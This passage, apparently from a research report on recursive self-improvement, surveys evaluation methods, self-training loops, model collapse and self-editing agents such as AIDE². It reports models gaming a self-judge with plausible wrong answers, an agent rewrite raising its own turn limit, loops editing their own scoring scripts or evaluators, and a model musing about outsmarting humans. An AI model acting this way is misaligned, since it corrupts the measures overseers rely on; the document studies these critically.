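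The run fills only the diagonal of the table. If each state of the system is always paired with its own improver, repeating the run only adds observations of the same two cells. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that such data are equally consistent with an improver that has become much better and with one whose changes make no difference. In some loops, random events can pair the same system with different improvers, but a loop that edits its own improver comes close to a fixed pairing.

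### The swap test

A swap test compares an earlier improver with a later one. Researchers give both identical copies of one system and the same budget, then audit what each produces. In the developers' test of MetaRSI, a system that also updates its own improvement procedure, the original and updated improvers each worked on a copy of the same released system. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, a 2.3-point advantage for the updated improver from that starting system.

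A comparison of two improvers has to keep everything else the same. If the new improver starts with useful program parts or saved solutions to the tasks that the old one lacks, the test no longer isolates its skill at making improvements. The budget should cover every resource that could affect the result, because two improvers that make the same number of proposals may use very different amounts of computing.

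*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In the first, both improvers receive the same data, so the comparison measures how well they use it. In the second, each collects its own data within the same limits, so the comparison also measures how well they choose what to try. The paper recommends repeating the comparison from several starting systems, since an improver may be good at fixing only one kind of weakness. It also requires the new improver to produce a real gain, because otherwise it could win just by doing less damage than the old one.

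A later improver is easy to swap for an earlier one when its knowledge is in a file. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends restoring an earlier copy of whatever holds the knowledge, such as notes, code or weights, while keeping the base model and tools the same. In a further test, the improver revises itself with and without its newly acquired knowledge. Removing notes leaves the rest of the improver intact, but restoring old weights also changes the system being revised, so this test needs a different design when the knowledge is in the weights.

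Researchers more often run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with one that can't. This fairly tests whether letting the improver change is worthwhile. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so a difference in their results doesn't show which improver would do better starting from the same system.

A swap test can also give mixed or inconclusive results. The improver in STOP, a 2024 system that rewrites its own improvement code, got better when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) calls its version the ignition test and reports an inconclusive result for AIDE².

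Even a clear win for the later improver would establish only one step of the process that Good described in 1965. Showing that improvement compounds requires a series of swap tests in which the improver's advantage grows. Total computing matters too, since a larger gain might come from using ten times as much of it.

### What the studies report

To find out how often researchers collect this evidence, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, up to 17 October 2026. They found 173 records, 106 of them posted since 1 September. They excluded surveys, theory and other papers without a tested loop, which left 114 studies. The table covers the 90 that described their own system as recursively self-improving.

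| Claim | Evidence counted | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | Tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Accumulation | Audits across rounds or checkpoints | 27 of the 45 that made the claim (60%) |
| Repeatability | At least two audited runs of the loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Better improver | Same starting system and matched budget | 4 of the 26 that made the claim (15%) |

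Of the 36 studies that fell short on the first row, 14 also used the test tasks to choose something, such as which version to report. Eight didn't state how the test related to the loop, five held out tasks for only part of the main result, and nine had no test beyond the development tasks. Only 17 of the 90 studies ran a null control, so few could measure how much of their gain came from selection alone.

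Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported a related comparison, and the proposed method won in 22. But seven of the 23 compared a changing improver with a frozen one, nine tested something else, such as freezing the judge, and three used the same start without stating that the budgets matched. The other four were full swap tests. Three of them favoured the later improver, and one, STOP, had mixed results. MASS, one of the three favourable studies, used a single model as agent, judge and optimiser. Its scores rose when models did the judging but stayed about flat on two benchmarks that ran the code.

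The census has weaknesses that affect some of these numbers more than others. It found papers by their label, so it missed similar work under other names. An AI assistant proposed the initial codes, and when a person independently coded 30 studies, 177 codes differed. A third reader, who didn't know which codes came from whom, chose the person's code in 174 of those cases. Chen, Zhu and Zheng corrected the sample and revised their rules, but nobody checked most of the other codes individually.

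In the corrected sample, only 45% of the studies that called their systems recursively self-improving used fully held-out tasks, and 14% audited repeated runs. The 60% in the table is therefore probably too high. The count of swap tests is more reliable because a separate coder examined every study that claimed a better improver. There were only 26 such studies, however, so the share that ran a swap test could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 34%. The results were similar for twenty established works, 18 of them from outside the search. Eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP ran a matched swap test.

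A missing test doesn't mean a system failed to improve. The census records what researchers reported, and some may have run checks they left out. Full reruns can also take a lot of compute when each one trains a model.

### Bounded refinement and open-ended recursion

The five claims don't specify who decides what counts as better. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu classify research mainly by this question. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed evaluator outside it, such as a set of tests that the system can't edit. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or the improvement process itself, with no fixed outside standard. They classify nearly all of the papers as studying the bounded kind, usually with an automatic score and people checking the results.

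Their survey is a sample built from keyword searches, and one person checked the classification, so its counts are approximate. It also can't include AI companies' unpublished internal work. The overall imbalance is large enough that moderate errors wouldn't reverse it.

Chen, Wang and Qu rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators, followed by tests that run a program, learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence. They report that stronger self-improvement results tend to come with stronger evaluators, although this is their reading of the literature, not a measured law. In one experiment they cite, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers ten times without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check at the third step increased it again.

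An improver can get better without open-ended recursion. MetaRSI's updated improver won its swap test on sealed data, so it could become better at making improvements while the standard stayed fixed. However, the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the word "recursion" for systems that also strengthen the test, so that later rounds must pass a harder one that they still can't cheat. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's definition is easier to test because the evaluator can stay the same throughout.

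Once a loop changes its own evaluator, scores from different rounds are no longer directly comparable. A rise from 60% to 80% could mean a better system or a more lenient evaluator. Researchers can still audit the loop by scoring its early and late versions against a reference that the system can't alter. In 14 of the 90 studies in the census, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring criteria or tests, and eight of those studies reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes.

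## Training a model on its own outputs

Developers fine-tune models on synthetic data, meaning text that models wrote, because a model can write training examples far faster than people can and because gains stored in the weights don't depend on retrieval. A lesson in a memory store, by contrast, helps only if the harness retrieves it and the model follows it. In the usual loop, the current model answers a set of questions, a filter or scoring method identifies the better answers, training makes those answers more likely, and the new model starts the next round.

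Apart from chance, a model's weights determine the answers it generates, so generating them adds no new information. If a model trained on those answers is better, the improvement must come from another step, usually choosing which answers to keep.

### Answers checked against a key

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used an answer key to filter a model's outputs. They started with a large set of questions with known answers, a few worked examples, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. For each question, the model wrote a rationale (a few sentences of reasoning) and an answer. Software discarded every rationale that led to a wrong answer. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the remaining rationales and answers, then repeated the process with the new model until accuracy levelled off. Each round of fine-tuning began from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

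The loop approximately maximises

J = Σ P(the model answers question i correctly)

where the sum runs over all the training questions. Only correct answers contribute to the weight update, so the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong, and the gains stop once it can't solve anything new. To get past this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer to each failed question and asked for a rationale leading to it. One example asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The training data then included the rationale without the hint, as if the model had worked it out unaided.

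On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J reached 72.5%. It scored 36.6% with only worked examples in its prompt, and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers without rationales. A model 30 times larger, fine-tuned on the answers, scored 73.0%, and people score 89%.

The new information in STaR comes from the answer key, which covers the 9,741 training questions in CommonsenseQA. STaR keeps rationales whose answers match the key, without checking the reasoning. With five options per question, a random guess is right one time in five, so some faulty rationales are kept.

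### Answers the model judges itself

Many tasks, such as writing a helpful letter, have no answer key. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model score its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of good answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer, chosen because the scores agreed with human rankings. A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times from 0 to 5, and the three scores were averaged. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusted the model's weights to make the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the other.

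The starting model then went through two rounds of this training, the first using 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. GPT-4 rated the model's answers above GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time at the start, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. In blind comparisons on 50 instructions, human judges also favoured the later versions, although the judges were the researchers themselves. The average answer more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to get higher scores.

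Most of the outside information came from the human examples used before the loop began, and the loop itself added little more than new prompts. In the detailed breakdown of results, mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. Accuracy also fell between the starting model and the final one, from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of difficult science questions and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions from web searches.

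The model also became a slightly better judge. It agreed with human rankings of pairs of answers 78.7% of the time before the self-training and 81.7% afterwards. Since the judge decides what the next model learns from, the model may have become better at improving itself. A swap test could check this by training identical copies of one model on the earlier and later judges' choices and comparing the results, but the study didn't include one.

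If the judge stays the same while the answers improve, its scores eventually stop distinguishing better answers from worse ones. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, which adds a third role in which the model evaluates its own judgments and trains on those evaluations. This can improve the model's judging, but the standard still comes from the same model.

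### Problems the model sets itself

In self-play, the model also supplies the problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them. For example, given a program that doubles a number and adds one, and the input 3, the model may have to predict the output, 7. It may instead have to find an input that gives 7, or write the program from example inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter checks the model's work by running the code and comparing the results.

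The proposer earns a reward that depends on the solver's average success rate, r:

reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts receives a reward of 0.75, and a task that it always or never solves receives zero. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards to tasks that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty.

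The average score of Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter coding model on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, even though all its training problems were about code. Larger models gained more on the overall average: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

"Zero data" in the paper's subtitle means that nobody wrote questions or answers for this stage, although Qwen2.5 had already learned from a vast amount of human text. The score of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. But that earlier model started from the general version of Qwen2.5. When Zhao and colleagues also started from the general version, their model scored 46.8, compared with 48.6 for the model trained on curated problems. Curated problems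 also improved Llama 3.1 8B more, by 4.5 points compared with 3.2 for Zhao and colleagues' method.

Training the model to propose tasks as well as solve them raised the score only modestly, from 45.4 to 46.8. The interpreter probably matters more, because it supplies new information. Running a program can show that the model's prediction was wrong, which asking the same model again may not do. But the interpreter checks only the answer, not the reasoning. The Llama version once wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and nothing in the reward discouraged this.

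### Self-play without a referee

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems from GSM8K, judge its own answers without seeing a key, and train on the resulting pairs with DPO. Zhou measured accuracy with a hidden key that was not used in training. This is the experiment, mentioned earlier and cited by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, in which the judge ended up passing 94% of the answers although only about 20% were right.

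The judge's pass rate, p, depends on the model's accuracy, a, and on how often the judge accepts right answers, t, and wrong ones, f:

p = at + (1 − a)f

At the start, 21% of the model's answers were correct (a = 0.21). The judge accepted 96% of the correct answers (t = 0.96) and 65% of the wrong ones (f = 0.65), which gives an overall acceptance rate of 0.72. In one full run, training raised f to 0.91 and left a and t almost unchanged, so nearly all of the apparent progress came from wrong answers that the model had learned to make acceptable to the judge. Those answers looked orderly but contained arithmetic mistakes. They were shorter on average than the wrong answers accepted before training, so the model hadn't simply exploited a preference for longer answers.

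The pass rate p can't exceed 1, so the gap between it and the accuracy a can't exceed 1 − a. A model that gets 20% right can have a gap of up to 80 points, and one that gets 84% right can have a gap of up to 16. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring a format that suppressed reasoning. When Qwen models could write out their reasoning, they got 76 to 88% right and the gap was 9 to 13 points. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence about a strong model on easy problems. It is more relevant to problems that a model mostly gets wrong, where a developer would most want the loop to help.

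Two further experiments help to locate the cause. In one, Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same but rewarded matches with the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's inflation disappeared. In the other, the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, and its rate of accepting wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. Just telling it to recompute the answer had not helped, apparently because the answer it was judging influenced the calculation.

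A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. In this case, the judge could solve about 93% of the problems on which the other answer was wrong, so the model had an ability that the restricted answer format had kept it from using. A self-judging loop can improve on the model's first answers if judging involves more computation than answering did, but it can't teach the model a fact that is in neither its weights nor its prompt.

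### What happens without any filter

The effect of training on unfiltered outputs is easiest to see if we replace the language model with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ². We draw n samples from it and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. We then draw n samples from the new distribution and repeat the process.

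The fitted mean is the samples' own average, m, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from m. If μ is the true mean, then:

average of (x − μ)² = average of (x − m)² + (m − μ)²

The left side has an expected value of σ². The last term is the squared error of the average, whose expected value is σ²/n. The expected fitted variance is therefore the difference between them:

σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n)

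Each generation multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of samples per generation, so after t generations it is σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance after 100 generations is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Suppose the original distribution describes adults' heights, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. After 100 generations, the expected variance has fallen from 100 to 37 square centimetres, and the mean has drifted at random by a root-mean-square distance of about 8 centimetres. The median run keeps only about 13% of the variance, less than the average of 37%, because a few runs in which the variance stays large pull up the average.

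Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, so its expected value stays constant. In a typical run, the variance still shrinks to about 36% of its original value, because random errors multiply from one generation to the next. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also treats repeated retraining as a random walk of the model's parameters. It finds that samples of a fixed size cause an irreversible loss of information and that biased estimates speed up the loss. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 samples per generation, the expected variance would still be 99% of its original value after 100 generations.

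Text contains many rare words and facts, and a sample can miss some of them. A word that occurs on average once in a million words has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of a million words. If the next model learns only from the frequencies in that sample, it gives the word a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

Total collapse would take far longer. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) considers a distribution over N outcomes with D samples per generation. If the outcomes start out equally likely, it takes on the order of D log N generations until only one is left. For 1,000 words and a million samples, that is about seven million generations. The paper concludes that total collapse poses almost no present threat, but notes that rare outcomes may vanish much sooner.

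### Model collapse and the original data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this kind of degradation widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which demonstrated it in OPT-125m, a small language model. Ilia Shumailov told Gizmodo that models break down "due to indiscriminate training on synthetic data". According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), the 2024 paper's account identifies three kinds of error: a finite sample misses parts of the true distribution, the model may be unable to represent that distribution, and training may fail to find the best fit. The bell-curve example has only the sampling error, because a normal distribution can represent the original perfectly.

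Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that earlier experiments mostly threw away the old data in each generation. They trained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on short children's stories. When each model learned only from the previous model's stories, error on test stories rose with every generation, and by the eighth, one model's output included the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers instead kept the original stories and added each generation's output to them, the error stayed level or fell.

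Keeping everything also makes the training set larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested entirely synthetic sets that grew at the same rate. Performance still got worse, though more slowly. They also worked out the mathematics for a simple model that fits a line through noisy data. The extra error after k generations grows like one of these sums:

| Training data | Growth of the extra error |
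|---|---|
| Only the latest outputs, always the same amount | 1 + 1 + 1 + … = k |
| Only the latest outputs, in growing amounts | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, roughly log k |
| The original data and all outputs so far | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never above 1.65 |

Keeping the data helps because generation i contributes only a fraction 1/i of the total, and its effect on the squared error is that fraction squared. The sum of these effects stays below a fixed limit, however many generations there are.

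The limit doesn't guarantee that the later models are good. In a test on images of faces, the error rose slowly even with the original data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The language experiment was also easier than real training, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories in simple English. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on a growing mixture can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone.

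Later papers appear to contradict one another, but much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes an argument that keeping the old data only delays collapse, and that each round may also need fresh real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as an error that grows without limit, whereas the 0.1% result concerns an error that stops falling, so both results can be true of the same model. A plateau is still a serious problem for a company that spends heavily on more data to improve its model.

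*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models rather than single chains. It finds that whether a model collapses depends on whether it learns from an unstable source, either directly or through other models. A model can train entirely on another model's outputs without collapsing if that other model learned only from stable data. The number of synthetic examples in a training set is therefore, by itself, a poor predictor of collapse.

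*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) uses equations for the spread of disease to describe how text collections and models contaminate each other. In three scenarios, contamination spread faster than it died out, and better detection of synthetic text had the most influence on the outcome. The scenarios use illustrative values, so they aren't forecasts. In the paper's experiments with GPT-2, a 2019 model, the share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 0.68 to 0.38.

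None of this rules out training a model on its own outputs if they are filtered well. STaR trains on synthetic text in every round, but it discards answers that don't match the answer key and starts each round from the original weights. Self-training can still narrow the range of a model's answers, since a filter that favours one correct method does nothing to preserve the others.

### Learning new things after release

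The loops described so far mostly improve abilities a model already has. Once a model is in use, its inputs also include facts that didn't exist when its training ended, and several research methods try to add these facts to its weights.

SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), a 2025 method, has the model write its own training material. Given a new passage, the model writes implications of the text and is briefly fine-tuned on them. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Material that leads to better answers earns a reward, so the model learns to write more useful material. The model still depends on the passage for new facts and on the test questions for feedback. The researchers reported better recall than from training on the passage alone, but successive updates still damaged earlier knowledge. The method also takes a lot of compute, because scoring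 each set of training material requires a separate round of fine-tuning and testing.

Self-distillation trains a model to do without help what it can already do with help. One copy of the model, the teacher, has a new document or worked example in its context window, while another copy, the student, doesn't. The student writes an answer, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's, so that the student's weights gradually come to hold what the context supplied. The method is called "on-policy" because the student learns from answers it wrote itself. Hou and colleagues report that on-policy training tends to cause less forgetting than training on other people's text, which pulls the model further from its original behaviour.

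Sparse memory fine-tuning limits how many weights training can change. The model has a large bank of memory slots, and each input uses only a few of them. Training updates the slots most specific to the new material. In experiments, this caused much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning for a similar gain in new knowledge. However, developers can't apply the method directly to models that lack such a memory bank.

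Older remedies also help. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned from a new collection of text with almost no drop in performance on the old one. Training included a small share of the old text and began by raising the learning rate again. Keeping some original data protects against forgetting as well as collapse. The same survey reports that fine-tuning on a series of new tasks can weaken a model's instruction following and safety training, and a test of general knowledge may not reveal this.

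Titans, a design Google researchers published around the start of 2025, contains a small network that acts as its memory and whose weights change as the model processes text. Text that the network predicts badly causes a larger update, and older contents gradually fade. This lets the model handle very long inputs without comparing every token with every other. A later Google design, Hope, has several such parts that update at different speeds. The memory normally resets with each new input, unless the developer saves the changed weights. It therefore usually works more like a longer context window than lasting knowledge.

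A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a separately trained copy for each of a million users would take 140 petabytes. Adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model, need much less storage, but the company would still have to test each one for forgetting and for harmful things it had learned. A text file of notes takes up a few kilobytes, and the user can read it.

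There is no clear public documentation of a generally available frontier model that learns through lasting changes to its weights while people use it. Any such negative finding calls for caution because, as Chen, Wang and Qu point out, outsiders know only what the leading laboratories choose to publish.

### Training between versions

Deployed models learn from use, with a delay. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal accounts when the user's settings allow it, and since 2025 Anthropic has also let consumer users choose whether their chats can be used for training. These conversations contain much that the model didn't write, including corrections, error messages and facts about the user's work. A correction made in May could therefore affect a model released in autumn, but the user has no practical way to trace it among millions of others.

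The delay can be much shorter. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit by using data on which suggestions people accept or reject. It releases new versions several times a day so that the feedback applies to the model currently in use. This feedback adds information the model lacked about which changes programmers wanted. But people may accept a suggestion with a bug they haven't noticed, and a model can raise its acceptance rate by offering only the easiest suggestions. Finding out whether a higher rate reflects better code would require a separate check of the finished code.

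Model outputs also enter training data more slowly through public text, when people post essays, code and answers that a model wrote and companies later collect some of them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, presumably with human and machine text accumulating together. That is closer to their condition that keeps the original data than to the one in which each generation replaces it. People also roughly filter what they post, since they tend to choose answers they like and may correct them first. But they can also post convincing mistakes, much like those that Zhou's judge missed.

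Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish loops by who approves the changes. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each one. In a human-on-the-loop system, software produces the signal, and people check the results and decide on release. A closed loop generates, approves and applies its own changes. STaR, self-rewarding training and Absolute Zero ran automatically from one answer to the next, but researchers wrote the procedures, chose when to stop and evaluated the final models. In retraining from usage, people supply much of the signal without deciding what the model learns from it, and the company decides which version to release. Titans applies its updates without anyone's approval, but its designers and an earlier training run fixed the rules for those updates.

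Model outputs can enter training data through public text, and nobody oversees this process. Someone posts an article that one company's model wrote, and another company may collect it for training a year later. Each developer can filter its own training set but can't control what other models and their users add to the web.

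## Agents that rewrite their own code and instructions

An agent can change how it works without retraining by editing its own harness. In the update rule, θ stays fixed and only s changes. Memory agents also change only s, but by adding notes for the model to read. An agent that rewrites its harness can also alter its tools, the code that selects what goes into the context window, and the code that determines when a task is finished.

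Code can work where instructions fail, because the model can ignore instructions. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a coding agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash had 12 turns to repair a fault in a Python project, and it sometimes stopped without checking a repair. It solved 2 of 40 held-out tasks. With rules in the prompt but no code to keep the model from quitting early, it solved 1. An edited harness that included such code solved 16 with the same 12-turn limit.

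*Self-Harness* (2026) has a clear version of the usual loop. The model attempts some tasks under the current harness, then studies the records of its attempts and proposes an edit. Each proposal has to name the behaviour it should change, the part of the harness it modifies and the evidence for it. The edited version then attempts test tasks, and a fixed rule decides whether to keep it. In the simplest case, the rule is:

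Hₜ₊₁ = H′ if g(M, H′) > g(M, Hₜ), and otherwise Hₜ

M is the frozen model, Hₜ is the current harness, H′ is the edited one, and g is the score on the test tasks. Self-Harness raised the pass rate in all nine combinations of model and benchmark tested. However, *TransHarness* (2026) points out that Self-Harness also used its "held-out" tasks to decide which edits to keep, so they can't serve as an independent check.

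### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help, which is impractical for real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a coding benchmark. The system started with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, it picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scorers with few descendants. The parent read the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposed a feature and added it to its own code to produce a new agent.

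The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored below its parent. A mediocre agent could therefore become the ancestor of a good one many iterations later. A loop that keeps only the best version would have discarded it.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the frozen model, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix problems in existing Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system used the same benchmarks to choose parents, so these figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat. But Zhang and colleagues also report that the new features helped with other models and on other benchmarks.

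They assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, since editing its own harness is a coding task. To test whether this helps, they ran a version in which the original agent made every edit, and the full system did better. This supports letting the improver change, but it isn't a swap test, because the two runs edited different agents as they progressed.

### What later systems changed

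Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that an agent's own score can differ from how well its descendants do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses parent agents by the success of their whole line of descendants. Live-SWE-agent, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also covers, writes new tools while it works on a task rather than in a separate round of improvement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure that maintained its archive and picked parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent let the system also edit the procedure that proposes changes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) combines harness edits with retraining. The model first proposes edits based on its failures, then trains by reinforcement learning inside the new harness. The retrained model proposes the next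 edits, focusing on tasks it never solved during training.

Since 2026, most of this research has been about whole harnesses. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes systems that keep banks of candidate edits, merge populations of them, or accept an edit only after it passes a validation test.

Testing every candidate takes a lot of compute. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that ran no benchmark tasks on its candidates during the loop. ELITE raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but ELITE finished 8.8 times faster than the first and 3.2 times faster than the second. The ELITE team includes Schmidhuber and others who developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine. If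 other teams can repeat the result, most of the gain from such loops may come from the model's judgement about good harness design, with testing adding only a few points.

### The two loops of AIDE²

AIDE² is one of the best-documented attempts to improve an agent that does AI research. Weco AI, a company that sells research agents, described it in September 2026 in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. The system has an inner loop, in which a research agent works on a task, and an outer loop, in which a second agent rewrites the first agent's code.

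In the inner loop, the research agent receives a working program and a measure of its performance. It writes new versions, runs them and reads their scores until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. The tasks involve training machine-learning models, solving optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving other agents' harnesses.

The research agent then chooses one solution to hand in. For a machine-learning task, it might have seen how well each version did on one set of data. Weco scores the chosen version on other data that the agent has never seen. The average of these private scores is the agent's grade:

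g(a) = (1/T) Σ rₜ(xₜ)

Here a is the research agent, T is the number of tasks, xₜ is the solution the agent submits for task t, and rₜ is the private score. Weco runs each task several times and averages the results. An agent that only learns to do well on the visible data does not raise its private score. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current agent on visible scores but not on private ones.

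The budget covers both the model's tokens and running its programs, so a rewritten agent can't raise its grade by using more resources. Without such a limit, a loop may do that. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, an unrestricted rewrite solved 17 of the 40 held-out tasks, one more than the version with restricted edits, but it had raised its own turn limit from 12 to 28.

In the outer loop, the second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents, then proposes a rewrite of the best one so far. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, it becomes the starting point for the next one. Weco calls this recursive self-improvement, but the agent proposing the rewrites stayed the same throughout the main run. It was Weco's production agent, which the company had developed over two years, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The research agent it revised ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

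The run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposed rewrites. The loop accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

### What changed in the code

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its work could descend from one early idea. The final agent instead divides its attempts among five strategies: conservative changes, aggressive rewrites, combinations of several models, specialised tuning, and simple robust solutions. For most steps it chooses a strategy with a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form picks the strategy j with the highest value of:

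average score of j + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where n is the number of attempts so far and nⱼ is the number that used strategy j. The second term is larger for strategies that the agent has rarely tried, so a strategy with a poor start gets another chance. In the other 30% of steps, the agent chooses at random, with better-scoring strategies more likely. Every five steps, it also takes the best solution found so far and tries to improve it with a different strategy.

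The final agent also uses shorter prompts. The starting agent put the code and output of every earlier attempt into each prompt, so prompts kept growing, and some runs ended when the prompt no longer fit in the context window. The final agent instead includes a short summary of recent attempts, plus up to three of the most common error messages if at least 15% of its programs crash. Towards the end of a run, its prompts were typically a seventh the size of the starting agent's on one benchmark and about a fiftieth the size on two others. Under a fixed budget, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts.

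Some of the accepted code appears to do nothing. One new rule was meant to avoid choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never changed the choice when Weco replayed it on later runs. Weco says it can't tell which parts of the final agent matter and which are leftovers from earlier rewrites.

Another edit changed how one task was scored. The task's private scoring script gave up on all its test cases if a single one failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Weco points out that the loop repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it, though a loop that can patch its scoring script could also damage it. The repair could have raised the grade without making the agent any better at research, and Weco doesn't report how much of the rise came from it.

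### Seven accepted rewrites and chance

In the null loop, where every proposal is only as good as the starting system, 99 proposals produce an average of 4.2 acceptances. Weco's paper does not compare its counts with this figure, so the comparison here is this report's own. The null loop would accept seven or more proposals about 11% of the time. If the two shorter lists of acceptances also came from 99 proposals each, the three runs accepted 13 in total, while three null loops would accept an average of 12.6.

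Weco never graded proposals that crashed, so fewer than 99 could have been accepted by chance. This only slightly lowers the number of acceptances expected by chance, because later proposals add little to the sum. With 70 graded proposals, that number would still be 3.8. Weco's candidates also all attempted the same tasks, so their errors may be similar. If so, chance would produce fewer acceptances.

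The timing of the seven acceptances is a little more encouraging. The null loop accepts most of its changes early, because each lucky score raises the record that later changes must beat. After step 20, it would accept 1.5 changes on average, whereas AIDE² accepted five. The null loop would accept at least five only about 2% of the time, but this figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is because the cut-off was chosen after seeing the results.

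The size of the gain doesn't settle the question either. In a null loop of this length, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 would produce the whole 0.075 rise on average. Weco treats differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, but this doesn't show whether that variation is close to 0.03.

### Four benchmarks outside the loop

Private data keeps the research agent from tuning its solutions to the test, but the outer loop still used the private grade to choose among 99 candidates. Weco's claim therefore depends on four benchmarks that were not used in that selection. ALE-Bench uses optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses tasks from machine-learning research. The task in WeatherBench 2 is to improve a physics-based weather-forecasting program. The scores below use different scales,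 and each ± is one standard error.

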